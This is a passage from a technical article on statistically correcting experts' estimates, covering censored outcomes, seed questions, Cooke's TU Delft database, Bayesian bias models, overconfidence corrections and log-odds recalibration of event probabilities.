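The batteries have lasted six years so far, so the expert's estimate of eight is at most 1.33 times their true life. Statisticians call such an observation censored. It contributes to the likelihood the probability that ln E is below 0.29, which is Φ((0.29 − b)/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Entering six years as the outcome would be wrong, and leaving the row out until the batteries fail would over-represent batteries that failed early. A bound can be quite informative. If the batteries are still working after 16 years, the expert's estimate was too low by at least a factor of two.

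Yes-or-no questions with a deadline have a similar problem. "Will this happen by 2035?" can settle as yes on any day before the deadline, but as no only at the end. An expert might give a probability of 20% to each of 100 such questions with ten years to run. If he is right and the 20 events are spread evenly over the decade, six questions will have settled after three years, all as yes. His estimates would then look too low, because he gave 20% to six events that all happened.

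The simplest remedy is to leave out every question until its deadline has passed, even if it has already been settled. This wastes information if most deadlines are far off, as they are for many forecasts about AI. Another option is to calculate what the expert's probability implied for the time elapsed. At a constant rate, 20% over ten years implies 6.5% over three years. We would then expect six or seven events out of 100, and six have happened. This calculation uses all 100 questions, but it needs an assumption about timing that the expert may never have made. It is better to ask the expert at the start how likely each event is to happen by each of several dates.

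### Which estimates get into the record

People remember the predictions that went badly wrong. Suppose an expert has no bias and a dispersion of 0.9, and his colleagues recall only the cases in which the truth was at least five times his estimate. Those are about 4% of his cases, and in them the truth was typically seven times his estimate. An analyst who relies on the colleagues for examples will wrongly conclude that the expert is strongly biased toward low estimates.

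To avoid this, the analyst should choose the source of the estimates before looking at any outcomes, then trace every estimate in it (every failure rate in a certain report, for instance) and keep those with no outcome yet as censored rows. A literature search offers less protection. Shirazi gathered more than 1,900 estimates in over 60 disciplines, but could find only those that somebody had chosen to publish.

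Experts also revise their estimates. In the table, the expert gave the feed pump a failure rate of 2 × 10⁻³ in 2016. If he saw eight failures in the first 2,000 demands and raised his figure to 4 × 10⁻³, his log error would shrink from −0.92 to −0.22, mostly because he had copied the plant's count. The record should hold every version with its date and what the expert knew at the time. To correct a new estimate, the analyst should use the version the expert made with about as much information as he has now. If he is judging a component that nobody has operated yet, the analyst should use the 2016 figure. Entering both versions as separate rows would count one judgment twice.

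### Seed questions

Outcomes can take decades to observe, but an analyst can build a record sooner by asking the expert extra questions whose answers the analyst already knows, or will know soon, and the expert does not. Roger Cooke of the Delft University of Technology built a method of scoring and weighting experts around such questions, which he calls seed or calibration variables. Experts usually state a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for each variable.

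*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives an example from a study of food-borne illness at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Experts in the study were asked how many of the 11,277 samples of raw ground beef tested in 2016, from 1,193 establishments, were positive for Salmonella. The answer was 200. The medians of the 48 experts averaged 533, an error ratio of 2.7 and a log error of 0.98. Some of that error comes from the averaging, since the median of the experts' combined distribution was close to 200. The estimate and outcome are otherwise an exemplary pair, because the question fixes the year, the product and the number of samples, and the answer has no sampling error since the question asks about the count itself.

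Seed questions also avoid most of the problems above. The analyst decides which ones to ask, every one gets an answer, and nobody can revise an estimate after partial news. But the questions have to come from the expert's field. *TU Delft expert judgment data base* (Cooke and Goossens, 2008) cites research in which performance on general-knowledge ("almanac") questions did not predict performance in the expert's field.

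Cooke and Goossens argue that suitable seed questions must exist for any problem that experts can usefully judge, because real expertise requires theories and measurements closely related to the unknown quantity, even if nobody can measure the quantity itself. Researchers cannot test how toxic a substance is to humans, for example, but they can measure its effect on other species. If researchers cannot find seed questions, Cooke and Goossens advise settling for a result without scientific standing, such as a survey of expert opinion.

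### The TU Delft database

Cooke and his colleagues have kept the answers from their studies, and Cooke's website offers all of them. This collection is probably the largest source of expert estimates with known outcomes. In 2008 it covered 45 expert panels.

| Field | Experts | Variables | Elicitations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 98 | 2,203 | 20,461 |
| Chemical and gas industry | 56 | 403 | 4,491 |
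| Water pollution, dikes and flood barriers | 49 | 212 | 3,714 |
| Aerospace and aviation | 51 | 161 | 1,149 |
| Occupational safety and buildings | 13 | 70 | 800 |
| Health | 46 | 240 | 2,979 |
| Banking and real estate | 24 | 119 | 4,328 |
| Volcanoes and dams | 231 | 673 | 29,079 |
| Other | 19 | 56 | 762 |

Cooke and Goossens give totals of 521 experts, 3,688 variables and 67,001 elicitations, somewhat less than the sum of the rows. Most of the variables have no outcome because they are the unknowns the studies were meant to estimate. The seed questions in their list of studies add up to 778, about a fifth of the total number of variables.

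The studies since 2006 are better documented and more uniform. Cooke and colleagues count 49 of them, with 530 experts and 580 seed questions. *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination*, an appendix to their paper, lists studies on topics including ice sheets, Asian carp in Lake Erie, air traffic controllers' errors, terrorism and political violence, each with between 7 and 21 seed questions. By the time Cooke published *Wisdom or Madness* (2025), the collection had grown to 107 panels, averaging 11 experts and 14 seed questions each.

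For quantities that are always positive, an analyst can convert these data to log errors by dividing each expert's median by the true value and taking the logarithm. The later studies have no experts in common, so each expert contributes only a dozen or so rows. These rows provide little evidence about any individual, but the whole set shows how far experts' estimates in general tend to be from the true values.

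Some rows repeat the same judgment. In a study of Dutch dikes, each expert estimate was checked against several measurements, so Cooke and Goossens counted the 47 seed questions as an effective 10 when comparing the study with others. Outcomes of zero also cause trouble, because relative error divides the miss by the true value. Cooke and colleagues therefore calculated relative errors for only the 569 of 580 forecasts with a nonzero outcome. They lost few forecasts, but a record of rare failures could lose most of its rows that way.

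Relative errors can also become extremely large when outcomes are merely small. Cooke averaged them over 10,189 forecasts and found that the average did not converge, because larger and larger errors kept appearing. In one case, the panel's average forecast differed from a very small true value by eight orders of magnitude. He then excluded outcomes below 0.1, but the effect of this cutoff depends on the units. It removes a length recorded as 0.05 meters but keeps the same length recorded as 50 millimeters. Taking natural logarithms helps a good deal, since a difference of eight orders of magnitude becomes an error of about 18. An error of that size would still dominate a record in which most errors are near 1, so the analyst should check the row for a mistaken unit or a misread question before fitting a model.

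Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, concludes that analysts should collect probability distributions from experts, not only point estimates. A record that keeps all the stated percentiles lets analysts work with distributions later.

### Whether seed questions resemble the real ones

A bias learned from seed questions is useful only if the expert makes the same kind of error on the quantities of interest. Cooke and colleagues randomly reassigned answers among the members of each panel to test whether the differences between experts on seed questions could be due to chance. The shuffled panels almost never showed differences as large as the real ones, so some experts are better than others at answering seed questions. It is harder to check whether they are also better at estimating the quantities of interest, because the true values are usually unknown.

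A Dutch study of real estate risk is one of the exceptions. The 16 seed questions were about office rent indices in large cities, and the quantities of interest were rents for an investment firm's own properties, which Cooke and Goossens could look up a year later. They score calibration by the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance, so a score near zero is bad. The portfolio manager who did best on the seed questions scored 0.33 on them, and 0.82 once the 15 actual rents were included. An equal-weight combination of all five experts fell from 0.06 to 0.005. Good and bad performance both carried over, though city rents and the rents of particular buildings are very similar quantities.

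The dike study had a wider gap, because its seed questions covered the ratio between predicted and measured water levels about 2 meters above the baseline, and the study needed that ratio above 3.5 meters. An expert could be accurate about ordinary high water but wrong about extreme floods. Most risk models have this difficulty, since they need estimates for rare events but the observed outcomes come from common ones.

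In a study of space debris, the seed questions failed. The study was about the flux of debris over the next ten years, but the questions asked how many tracked particles had entered orbit in each year from 1961 to 1986. The experts did not know the yearly figures and assumed steady growth, whereas the real numbers varied almost at random. Their errors on those questions are weak evidence of how well they understood future debris.

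Seed questions also usually settle within a year or two, while the quantities of interest may take decades. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* found that accuracy declined faster with time on topics where experts had no advantage in shorter-range forecasts. Short-range questions can therefore help identify the topics on which long-range estimates deserve least trust. They cannot by themselves show how large the long-range errors will be, so an analyst who relies on them should add extra variance to the error model for the difference between the two sets of questions, known as transfer uncertainty.

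## Estimating bias and dispersion from the record

The valve example treated the expert's bias and dispersion as known. To estimate them from a short record, the analyst starts with a prior for the bias and updates it with the log errors.

### Updating the bias when the dispersion is known

Suppose first that the analyst knows σ and needs only b. Let the prior for b be normal with mean b₀ and standard deviation τ, and let the record contain n log errors with average ē. Each log error is normal around b, so the analyst can weight by precision, as for the valve:

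1/v = 1/τ² + n/σ²

b̂ = v(b₀/τ² + nē/σ²)

Here b̂ is the posterior mean of the bias and v is its posterior variance. With b₀ = 0 and τ = 1, the analyst does not know whether the expert estimates too high or too low, and would not be surprised by a factor of 2.7 either way. Suppose σ is 0.9 and the average log error is −0.7, so the expert's estimates are typically half the true value. With one outcome, the record gets 55% of the weight and b̂ is −0.39, so the analyst multiplies the expert's next estimate by e^0.39, or about 1.5. With five outcomes, b̂ is −0.60 and the factor is 1.8.

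The corrected estimate also has to include the remaining uncertainty about b. Since ln u = ln u′ − b − ε, the variance of ln u is σ² + v if the analyst has no other information about u. The table shows the result for an estimate of 1 × 10⁻⁴.

| Outcomes in the record | Mean of b | Standard deviation of b | Correction factor | Standard deviation of ln u | 90% interval for u |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
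| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.35 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ to 9.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1 | −0.39 | 0.67 | 1.5 | 1.12 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ to 9.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 5 | −0.60 | 0.37 | 1.8 | 0.97 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ to 9.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 20 | −0.67 | 0.20 | 2.0 | 0.92 | 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ to 8.9 × 10⁻⁴ |
| unlimited | −0.70 | 0 | 2.0 | 0.90 | 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ to 8.9 × 10⁻⁴ |

The upper end of the interval hardly moves, because the record raises the median and narrows the spread at about the same pace. Most of the improvement comes from the first five outcomes. An analyst who corrected for the bias after one outcome but ignored the remaining uncertainty about that bias would put the upper end at 6.5 × 10⁻⁴, about 30% too low.

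The choice of τ matters most when the record is short. An analyst who trusted the expert enough to set τ to 0.3 would still have a b̂ of only −0.25 after five outcomes, which gives a correction factor of 1.3.

### When the dispersion is unknown too

The usual prior for both parameters together is the normal-inverse-gamma. It gives σ² an inverse-gamma distribution with shape a₀ and scale g₀ and, for any given σ², gives b a normal distribution with mean b₀ and variance σ²/κ₀. In effect, κ₀ is the number of imaginary past cases behind the prior for b, and 2a₀ is the number behind the prior for σ. After n log errors eᵢ the posterior has the same form, with

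κₙ = κ₀ + n

bₙ = (κ₀b₀ + nē)/κₙ

aₙ = a₀ + n/2

gₙ = g₀ + ½Σ(eᵢ − ē)² + κ₀n(ē − b₀)²/(2κₙ)

The expert's next log error then has a Student-t distribution with 2aₙ degrees of freedom, center bₙ and squared scale (gₙ/aₙ)(1 + 1/κₙ). This distribution resembles the normal but has heavier tails.

Suppose the five log errors were −1.9, −1.2, −0.6, −0.3 and 0.5, which average −0.7. A prior with b₀ = 0, κ₀ = 0.81, a₀ = 2 and g₀ = 1.62 matches the earlier one when σ is 0.9. The formulas give b₅ = −0.60, nine degrees of freedom and a scale of 0.95. The correction factor is still 1.8, but the 90% interval now extends a factor of 5.7 on either side of the corrected estimate, compared with 5.0 when σ was known. The difference is larger in the tail, where the true rate now has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being more than 58 times the corrected estimate, compared with 20 times when σ was known.

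The prior also limits how far a lucky run can lower the analyst's estimate of σ. If the standard deviation of the five errors had been 0.3, the estimate would have fallen only to about 0.66, because five cases are weak evidence of such consistency.

The Student-t model also works better when an estimate is far from the prior, such as an estimate of 1 × 10⁻⁸ for the valve whose prior median was 1 × 10⁻³. With normal errors and five past outcomes, the posterior median is about 5 × 10⁻⁷. With Student-t errors, the posterior peaks near 9 × 10⁻⁵ on the log scale, because a huge error by the expert is more probable under this model.

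If ln u has a Student-t distribution, its tails are so heavy that the mean of u is infinite, which is a problem for PRAs that use the mean in later calculations. The analyst can avoid this by giving u a lognormal prior or, if u is a probability, an upper limit of 1. The formulas also require an exact log error for every case. When the record contains zero counts or censored outcomes, the analyst must compute the posterior numerically.

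### Borrowing from other experts and other questions

Most experts have short records, but the analyst may have records for their colleagues. Treating each expert separately wastes that information, and giving them all one bias ignores real differences. Partial pooling is a compromise in which each expert's bias comes from a normal distribution for the group, with mean μ and standard deviation τ. The data for all the experts determine μ and τ. The estimate for expert j, with nⱼ cases averaging ēⱼ, is then

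b̂ⱼ = wⱼēⱼ + (1 − wⱼ)μ, where wⱼ = τ²/(τ² + σ²/nⱼ)

Suppose μ is −0.4, τ is 0.5 and σ is 0.9. An expert with two cases averaging −1.5 has an estimated bias of −0.82 and a correction factor of 2.3, instead of the 4.5 calculated from his cases alone. With twenty cases and the same average, his estimated bias would be −1.35 and his factor 3.8. A newcomer with no record gets the group's factor of 1.5, plus extra variance of τ² because the analyst does not know his individual bias.

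The same method works across types of question. An expert may be optimistic about repair times and accurate about valves, so the model can let his bias on each type differ from his general bias. If the record covers several types, the spread of those differences estimates the transfer uncertainty, but only for types similar to those in the record.

*A Bayesian method for calibration and aggregation of expert judgement* (Hartley and French, 2020) uses a clustering algorithm to group experts whose median answers to the seed questions are close. This avoids guessing the groups from job titles, but with a dozen seed questions some clusters will arise by chance.

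The layout of the record also limits what the analyst can learn. *Bayesian Methodology for Model Uncertainty Using Model Performance Data* (López Droguett and Mosleh, 2008) distinguishes two kinds of data on the errors of predictive models, including fire models. In a homogeneous pool, all the estimates are of one quantity and share one set of error parameters. In a nonhomogeneous pool, each estimate has its own true value and the error parameters can vary from case to case, so the analyst estimates their distribution. Shirazi applied both to expert judgment and added a hybrid pool, which contains several estimates of each of several quantities.

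The layout matters because experts can share an error on a particular quantity. If this shared error has a standard deviation of 0.7 and each expert's private error has a standard deviation of 0.57, together they give the usual scatter σ of 0.9. Twelve estimates of one quantity then leave a standard error of 0.72 on the general bias, because all twelve contain the same shared error. Twelve estimates of twelve different quantities reduce it to 0.26. Three estimates of each of four quantities give 0.39, but only this layout lets the analyst measure the two kinds of scatter separately.

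Shirazi's benzene data contain seven estimates of each of three concentrations. The geometric means of the estimates were 22%, 21% and 47% too high, and the estimates of any one concentration had a log standard deviation of about 0.4. An analyst who calculated the bias from the third concentration alone would have overcorrected the estimates of the other two.

Shirazi pooled 1,922 errors from every field into a "generic" likelihood for experts without a record. Its median error ratio is 1.27, so it divides a new estimate by 1.27. This figure seems to be a mistake, because the generic likelihood omits a third parameter of the curve that Shirazi fitted to the data, which shifts the whole distribution down by 0.24. With the shift, the median error ratio is 1.03, close to the 1.0 in the data. The generic likelihood therefore corrects for a bias that the typical expert in the data did not have,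 which may help explain why it improved only about half of the estimates.

Sometimes experts differ because the quantity they are estimating varies. Human reliability analysis estimates the probability that operators make an error under given conditions, for example that they connect a backup supply too late when working at night. Podofillini and Dang (2013), in *A Bayesian approach to treat expert-elicited probabilities in human reliability analysis*, separate variability in the error probability from variability among the experts. If one expert states 0.01 and another 0.1, the first may be imagining a rested crew and the second an exhausted one. An analyst who attributed the whole gap to expert error would overestimate σ. *Bayesian modeling of expert elicitation in human reliability analysis* (2025) adds theoretical foundations and a Bayesian model of the elicitation step, because empirical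 data on operator errors are scarce.

### Bias that varies with the size of the quantity

A single b assumes that the expert is off by the same factor for common failures and rare ones. Perälä, Vanhatalo and Chrysafi (2020), in *Calibrating Expert Assessments Using Hierarchical Gaussian Process Models*, replace b with a curve. In their data, six fisheries experts estimated the status of 20 fish stocks, meaning the current biomass as a fraction of the biomass before fishing. Good assessments existed for 18 of the stocks, and the other two were simulated. The experts tended to overestimate the status of depleted stocks and underestimate that of healthy ones. These errors would partly cancel in an average over all stocks, which would hide the bias.

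The prior for each expert's curve is a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions. Here it favors smooth functions, so stocks of similar status get similar biases. In one version, experts with the same experience level share an average curve, which is partial pooling again. Another parameter multiplies the expert's claimed precision, and a value below 1 means the expert is overconfident.

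For four of the six experts, the typical estimate rose steadily with the true status, so the model could correct their estimates. The other two experts' estimates were nearly useless, and the model gave them little influence. On stocks left out of the fitting, the best version of the model gave the true status only about 1.18 times the probability density of a uniform guess, but none of the experts' uncorrected estimates beat the uniform guess.

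A flexible curve can also follow outliers too closely. In a simulated example, one outlying answer pulled the curve down in the middle, so that a single stated figure matched two true values and the posterior had two peaks. Perälä and colleagues therefore added a random error for each expert and stock to absorb an occasional very bad answer.

For failure rates, a straight line on the log scale may be enough:

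ln u′ = ln r + c(ln u − ln r) + ε

If r is 10⁻³ and c is 0.5, the expert is right on average about components that fail once in a thousand demands. For other components, his estimates move on average only half the distance from r to the true value on the log scale. If he states 10⁻⁴, the likelihood peaks at 10⁻⁵. Its spread on the log scale is 2σ because the correction also doubles his random errors.

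This correction needs a realistic prior, because sensible caution can produce the same pattern. An expert with noisy information about a valve should move his estimate toward the average for valves. His estimates will then look too high for valves with low true failure rates and too low for valves with high ones, even if nobody could have done better. When the noise is as large as the real variation among valves, he should move exactly halfway. A prior that describes that variation then cancels the correction and returns his own estimate of 10⁻⁴, whereas a flat prior on the log scale would give 10⁻⁵.

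### Intervals that are too narrow

Bias and overconfidence need separate corrections. Multiplying Expert A's estimates by four makes it unnecessary to widen his intervals. Without that correction, his intervals would have to be almost eight times as wide on the log scale.

Overconfidence is common. Hammitt and Shlyakhter (1999), in *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise*, report that typically 20–45% of true values fall outside the intervals people give as 98% certain. Physicists are overconfident too. When they remeasured fundamental constants, 10–40% of the new results were more than 2.3 reported standard deviations from the old ones, compared with the 2% a normal distribution would predict.

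The analyst could multiply every stated spread by one number, such as the 1.35 in the valve example, but some intervals are much worse than others. Shlyakhter (1994), in *An Improved Framework for Uncertainty Analysis*, used past errors in physical measurements, population projections and US energy projections to measure how often large surprises occur. In the version that Hammitt and Shlyakhter describe, the ratio t of the true standard deviation to the reported one varies from case to case. Its density is the upper half of a normal distribution that starts at 1:

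f(t) = √(2/π) · (1/k) · exp[−(t − 1)²/(2k²)] for t > 1

The single parameter k (which they call u) measures the degree of overconfidence. If x is the error divided by the reported standard deviation, its density is

p(x) = ∫₁^∞ f(t) · N(x; 0, t²) dt

At k = 0 the distribution is normal, and the probability of an error larger than two reported standard deviations is 5%. That probability rises to about 25% at k = 1, which fits physical and environmental measurements, and to almost 50% at k = 3, which fits population and energy projections. A stated 90% interval would have to be about 1.9 times as wide at k = 1, and 3.7 times as wide at k = 3, to contain the truth nine times in ten.

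The energy data were nearly 400 projections of demand in 1990, made in 1983, 1985 and 1987. The later projections were generally more accurate, but their ranges were narrower, so the distribution of normalized errors did not change. The forecasters had given low and high values without saying how likely the truth was to fall between them, and Shlyakhter and his colleagues treated the range as a 68% interval. The value of 3 would be higher if the forecasters had meant 90% intervals.

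Shlyakhter's model gives everyone in a field the same k and rules out underconfidence. Clemen and Lichtendahl (2002), in *Debiasing Expert Overconfidence*, estimate separate corrections for each expert. If an expert states a 5th percentile L, a median R and a 95th percentile U, the corrected values are

R* = βR

L* = R* − α_L(R − L)

U* = R* + α_U(U − R)

An α above 1 means the interval is too narrow on that side. The model spreads the probability evenly between the corrected percentiles and adds exponential tails.

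Clemen and Lichtendahl applied the model to the 26 yearly counts in the space-debris study, which had seven experts. For Expert 3, 18 of the 26 true values fell outside his 90% intervals, whereas two or three would be expected if he were well calibrated. The posterior medians were 0.41 for β, 2.07 for α_L and 7.73 for α_U. The model changed his stated percentiles for the next year from 572 to 2, from 712 to 335, and from 865 to 1,490.

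A hierarchical version fitted to all seven experts changed Expert 3's figures for the same year to 0, 374 and 1,418. It can also correct the judgments of a newcomer from the same field who has no record.

| Newcomer's percentiles | 5th | 50th | 95th |
|---|---|---|---|
| As stated | 400 | 450 | 500 |
| Corrected | 38 | 417 | 1,202 |

The corrected interval is almost twelve times as wide, partly because that study's seed questions were unsuitable. Intervals from people answering questions closer to their expertise would probably need less widening.

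Expert 3's shift is less convincing than the widening. A β of 0.41 means his medians were about 2.5 times too high, but the median ratio of true value to stated median in his 26 answers is 0.73. The true values fall into two clusters, one far below his medians and one near or above them, so they determine β poorly, and its posterior also has two peaks.

Hartley and French argue that three percentiles cannot identify a location correction and two width corrections, so the priors would determine almost everything. They fix β at 1 when experts give three percentiles and estimate it only when experts give five. This objection seems too strong for a long record, because the three corrections are the same for every question and the outcomes provide three conditions for estimating them: half the outcomes should fall below R*, 5% below L* and 5% above U*. With 26 outcomes, though, the analyst expects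 only one or two in each tail, so the width estimates depend heavily on a few cases and on the assumed shape of the distribution.

Hartley and French also note that the model assumes all the variables are on a similar scale. Multiplying raw distances can push the lower percentile below zero, and Clemen and Lichtendahl's algorithm then concentrates probability at zero. For failure rates, the analyst can avoid both problems by applying the same formulas to the logarithms of the percentiles and adding ln β to the log median.

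### Why estimates alone cannot reveal a shared bias

All these methods need outcomes. Suppose twelve experts estimate the failure rate of a new valve, and nobody has any outcomes for this valve or for their earlier estimates. Expert i's estimate is

ln uᵢ′ = ln u + c + dᵢ + εᵢ

where c is the bias they all share and dᵢ is that expert's departure from it. Adding any number to ln u and subtracting it from c leaves the right-hand side unchanged. If the estimates cluster around 10⁻⁴, the likelihood is therefore the same for a true rate of 10⁻⁴ with no shared bias as for a true rate of 10⁻³ that everyone puts ten times too low. Comparing the experts reveals only how they differ from each other.

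Adding experts determines the sum ln u + c more precisely, but only the priors determine how that sum is divided between ln u and c. Suppose u has the valve prior used earlier (median 10⁻³, log standard deviation 1.5) and c has a standard normal prior. Even with an unlimited number of experts, if the geometric mean of their estimates were 10⁻⁴, the posterior median of u would be 2.0 × 10⁻⁴, with a 90% interval from 5.2 × 10⁻⁵ to 8.0 × 10⁻⁴.

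An observed outcome for the target quantity breaks the tie. In the single-expert case, with σ = 0.9 and the same two priors, the expert states 10⁻⁴. The plant then tests the valve 10,000 times, and the valve fails four times. The table treats that count as a measurement of ln u with variance 1/4.

| Information | Median of u | Standard deviation of ln u | Mean of b | Standard deviation of b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
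| Priors only | 1.0 × 10⁻³ | 1.50 | 0 | 1.00 |
| After the estimate | 2.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.00 | −0.57 | 0.87 |
| After the estimate and the tests | 3.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.45 | −0.73 | 0.71 |
| If tests had fixed u at exactly 4 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 0 | −0.77 | 0.67 |

The mean of b moves from zero to −0.57 before any outcome is observed, because the estimate is ten times lower than the analyst's prior median. The model attributes 55% of that gap to an unusually reliable valve, 25% to bias and 20% to random error. The shift in b therefore depends on the prior for the valve. If the prior median had been 10⁻⁴, the same as the estimate, the mean of b would have stayed at zero.

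At that stage, the failure rate u and the expert's bias b have a correlation of −0.64 on the log scale, because a higher failure rate would mean that the expert had underestimated more. The four failures therefore raise the median of u and lower the mean of b together. The analyst would also apply the new value of b to the expert's estimates for untested valves, multiplying them by about 2.1.

The same calculation works for a panel's shared bias, c, but with only one outcome the analyst cannot separate c from a mistake that all the experts made about this valve. Once a panel has several members, the analyst therefore usually learns more about c from an outcome for a second valve than from another expert's opinion of the first.

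## Correcting event probabilities and forecast dates

A plant can measure a valve's failure rate, but many nodes in a risk model are single events, such as whether a regulator approves a design by a certain year. The expert states a probability for the event, which then either happens or does not.

The error ratio, which is the estimate divided by the outcome, does not work for events that either happen or don't. If the event happens, the outcome is 1 and the ratio equals the stated probability, and if it doesn't, the outcome is 0 and the ratio is undefined. A ratio learned from other kinds of estimates also fails when probabilities are large. If an expert's estimates are typically half what they should be, doubling his 40% chance of approval gives 80%, but doubling his 60% chance of refusal gives 120%.

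### The log-odds correction

Analysts avoid both problems by working with log-odds, which can take any value from minus infinity to plus infinity. If p is the stated probability, the correction is

logit P(event) = α + β · logit(p), where logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p))

The shift α multiplies the odds by e^α. If the expert states 5%, the odds are 1 to 19, and an α of 1.1 triples them to 3 to 19, or 13.6%. For small probabilities the odds nearly equal the probability, so this is about the same as dividing the probability by a median error ratio of one third. α has the opposite sign to the bias b, so correcting a negative b takes a positive α.

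The slope β stretches or compresses the stated log-odds. The expert's probabilities are too extreme if β is below 1 and too cautious if it is above 1. If β is 0, the stated probabilities contain no information. In the example, lowering β from 1 to 0.7 raises the corrected probability from 13.6% to about 28%.

| Stated probability | α = 1.1, β = 1 | α = 0, β = 0.7 | α = 1.1, β = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
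| 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.8% | 2.3% |
| 1% | 2.9% | 3.9% | 11% |
| 5% | 13.6% | 11% | 28% |
| 60% | 82% | 57% | 80% |
| 95% | 98% | 89% | 96% |

The slope has its largest effect on very small probabilities. A β of 0.7 by itself multiplies a stated 0.1% by eight. Few records contain enough events with stated probabilities this low to check the correction, so the analyst is usually extrapolating from a line fitted to less extreme probabilities.

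### Fitting the line to outcomes

Let yᵢ be 1 if event i happened and 0 if it did not, and let πᵢ be its corrected probability. The likelihood of a record of independent events is

L(α, β) = ∏ πᵢ^yᵢ · (1 − πᵢ)^(1 − yᵢ)

This is a logistic regression with the expert's log-odds as the only predictor. The analyst needs priors, such as normal distributions centered on 0 for α and on 1 for β, because the likelihood alone can give absurd answers. If an expert gave 5% to each of 20 events and none happened, maximizing the likelihood would push α to minus infinity and turn his next 5% into zero. With β fixed at 1 and a standard normal prior for α, the most probable α is −0.58, and his next 5% becomes 2.9%. If three of the 20 events had happened, α would be 0.84 and his next 5% would become 10.8%.

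*Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions* (Guthrie and Franck, 2023) tests whether a record calls for any correction. The test starts with even odds between a model with α = 0 and β = 1 and a model that fits both parameters. The main example is the website FiveThirtyEight's forecasts of a home win in the 868 games of a National Hockey League season. The fitted slope was 1.40, which suggests that the forecasts were too cautious, but the test gave a 99% probability that they needed no correction. Guthrie and Franck also invented a forecaster who picked numbers at random between 26% and 77%. The fitted slope for these forecasts was 0.07, which moved them all to between 51% and 56%, close to the 53% of games that home teams won.

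The 99% probability of calibration is weaker evidence than it seems. The approximation that Guthrie and Franck use favors the model without a correction by a factor equal to the number of forecasts. If fitting the parameters brings no improvement, the test gives a 97% probability of calibration after only 30 forecasts. In their simulations, cautious forecasters with poor information often looked well calibrated in small samples. The hockey slope is roughly two standard errors above 1, so a partial correction would be reasonable. Correcting the forecasts hardly affected accuracy, because most of them were close to 50%. The full correction lowered the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, from 0.236 to 0.235.

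Guthrie and Franck then spread the forecasts further apart until the probability that they are calibrated drops to 95%, which takes a slope of 1.96. A bettor may want forecasts this spread out. In a risk model, the same correction would turn a stated 5% into about 0.3%, a larger change than the outcomes justify.

### How little a yes-or-no outcome teaches

A yes-or-no outcome says much less about an expert than a measured failure rate does. When β is fixed at 1, the general variance formula in King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, reduces to

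Var(α) = 1 / Σ πᵢ(1 − πᵢ)

For a standard error of 0.5, the terms in the sum have to add up to 4.

| Probability of each event | Outcomes needed | Events expected among them |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 | 8 |
| 10% | 44 | 4.4 |
| 5% | 84 | 4.2 |
| 1% | 404 | 4.0 |
| 0.1% | 4,004 | 4.0 |

With 400 outcomes at a probability of 1%, the 90% interval for the correction to the odds still extends a factor of 2.3 either way. If the expert's dispersion is 0.9, three or four accurately measured failure rates would determine his bias about as well.

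The outcome of a rare event usually gives little information about an expert's bias, because nearly every outcome is the expected one. Suppose an expert gives an event a 1% probability, and the true odds are either his or three times his. If the event happens, the outcome favors the tripled odds by 2.9 to 1. If it doesn't, the outcome favors his odds by only 1.02 to 1. King and Zeng's data on international conflict have one observation for each pair of countries in each year since World War II, and only 1,042 of the 303,814 observations are of a pair at war. For estimating α, those data give about as much information as 4,150 events with even odds.

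Wang (2020), in *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events*, proves that the variance shrinks as the number of events grows, not the number of cases. When his simulated data grew from a thousand cases with about 20 events to a million cases with about 160, the typical error in α fell by only a factor of three, in line with the eightfold increase in events.

Since the events contain most of the information, researchers can save work by collecting all of them and only a sample of the non-events, but they then have to adjust α for the sampling. An analyst who keeps every event but only a tenth of the non-events, and makes no adjustment, will get an α that is too high by 2.3 and odds that are ten times too high. The same kind of error occurs if people remember the forecasts of things that happened and forget the rest. King and Zeng also warn that ordinary logistic regression underestimates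 the probability of rare events, sometimes noticeably even with thousands of cases.

The analyst also cannot see directly from single outcomes how much the expert's errors vary from case to case. If he states 5% for two events whose true probabilities are 2% and 12%, the analyst sees only whether each one happened. Such random errors tend to lower the fitted slope.

Sometimes the analyst knows how many events happened but not which ones. The analyst can then add the same α to every log-odds, choosing α so that the corrected probabilities sum to the known total. *Recalibration of Predictive Models as Approximate Probabilistic Updates* (2021) shows that this closely approximates the exact Bayesian answer. For example, an expert gives 10% to five events and 40% to another five, and the analyst learns that five of the ten happened. An α of 1.30 changes the probabilities to 29% and 71%. The exact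 answers are 27% and 73%, so the approximation is good even for ten events.

### A likelihood for stated probabilities

Logistic regression goes straight from the stated probability to the corrected one. Kahn (2004), in *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities*, follows Morris and models what the expert would say in each case. The expert's log-odds L have a normal distribution with mean μ₁ if the event is going to happen and μ₀ if it is not, with the same variance σ² in both cases. L₀ is the log-odds of the prior that the analyst and the expert share, such as a base rate. Kahn defines a bias b and a calibration coefficient κ:

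b = (μ₁ + μ₀)/2 − L₀

κ = (μ₁ − μ₀)/σ²

Bayes' theorem then gives corrected log-odds of

L* = κ(L − b) + (1 − κ)L₀

This is the same line as before, with β = κ and α = (1 − κ)L₀ − κb. An analyst with few outcomes can therefore set α and β by judging the expert's bias and overconfidence.

The formula also shows that α depends on the base rate unless β is 1. For example, suppose an expert forecasts events that happen 10% of the time. His log-odds average −1 before events that happen and −4 before those that do not, with a variance of 4. That gives a κ of 0.75 and a b of −0.30, so a stated 5% is corrected to 7.4%. If he has the same κ and b in a field where the base rate is 1%, his 5% should be corrected to 4.2%. An analyst who used α from the first field would instead raise it to 7.4%.

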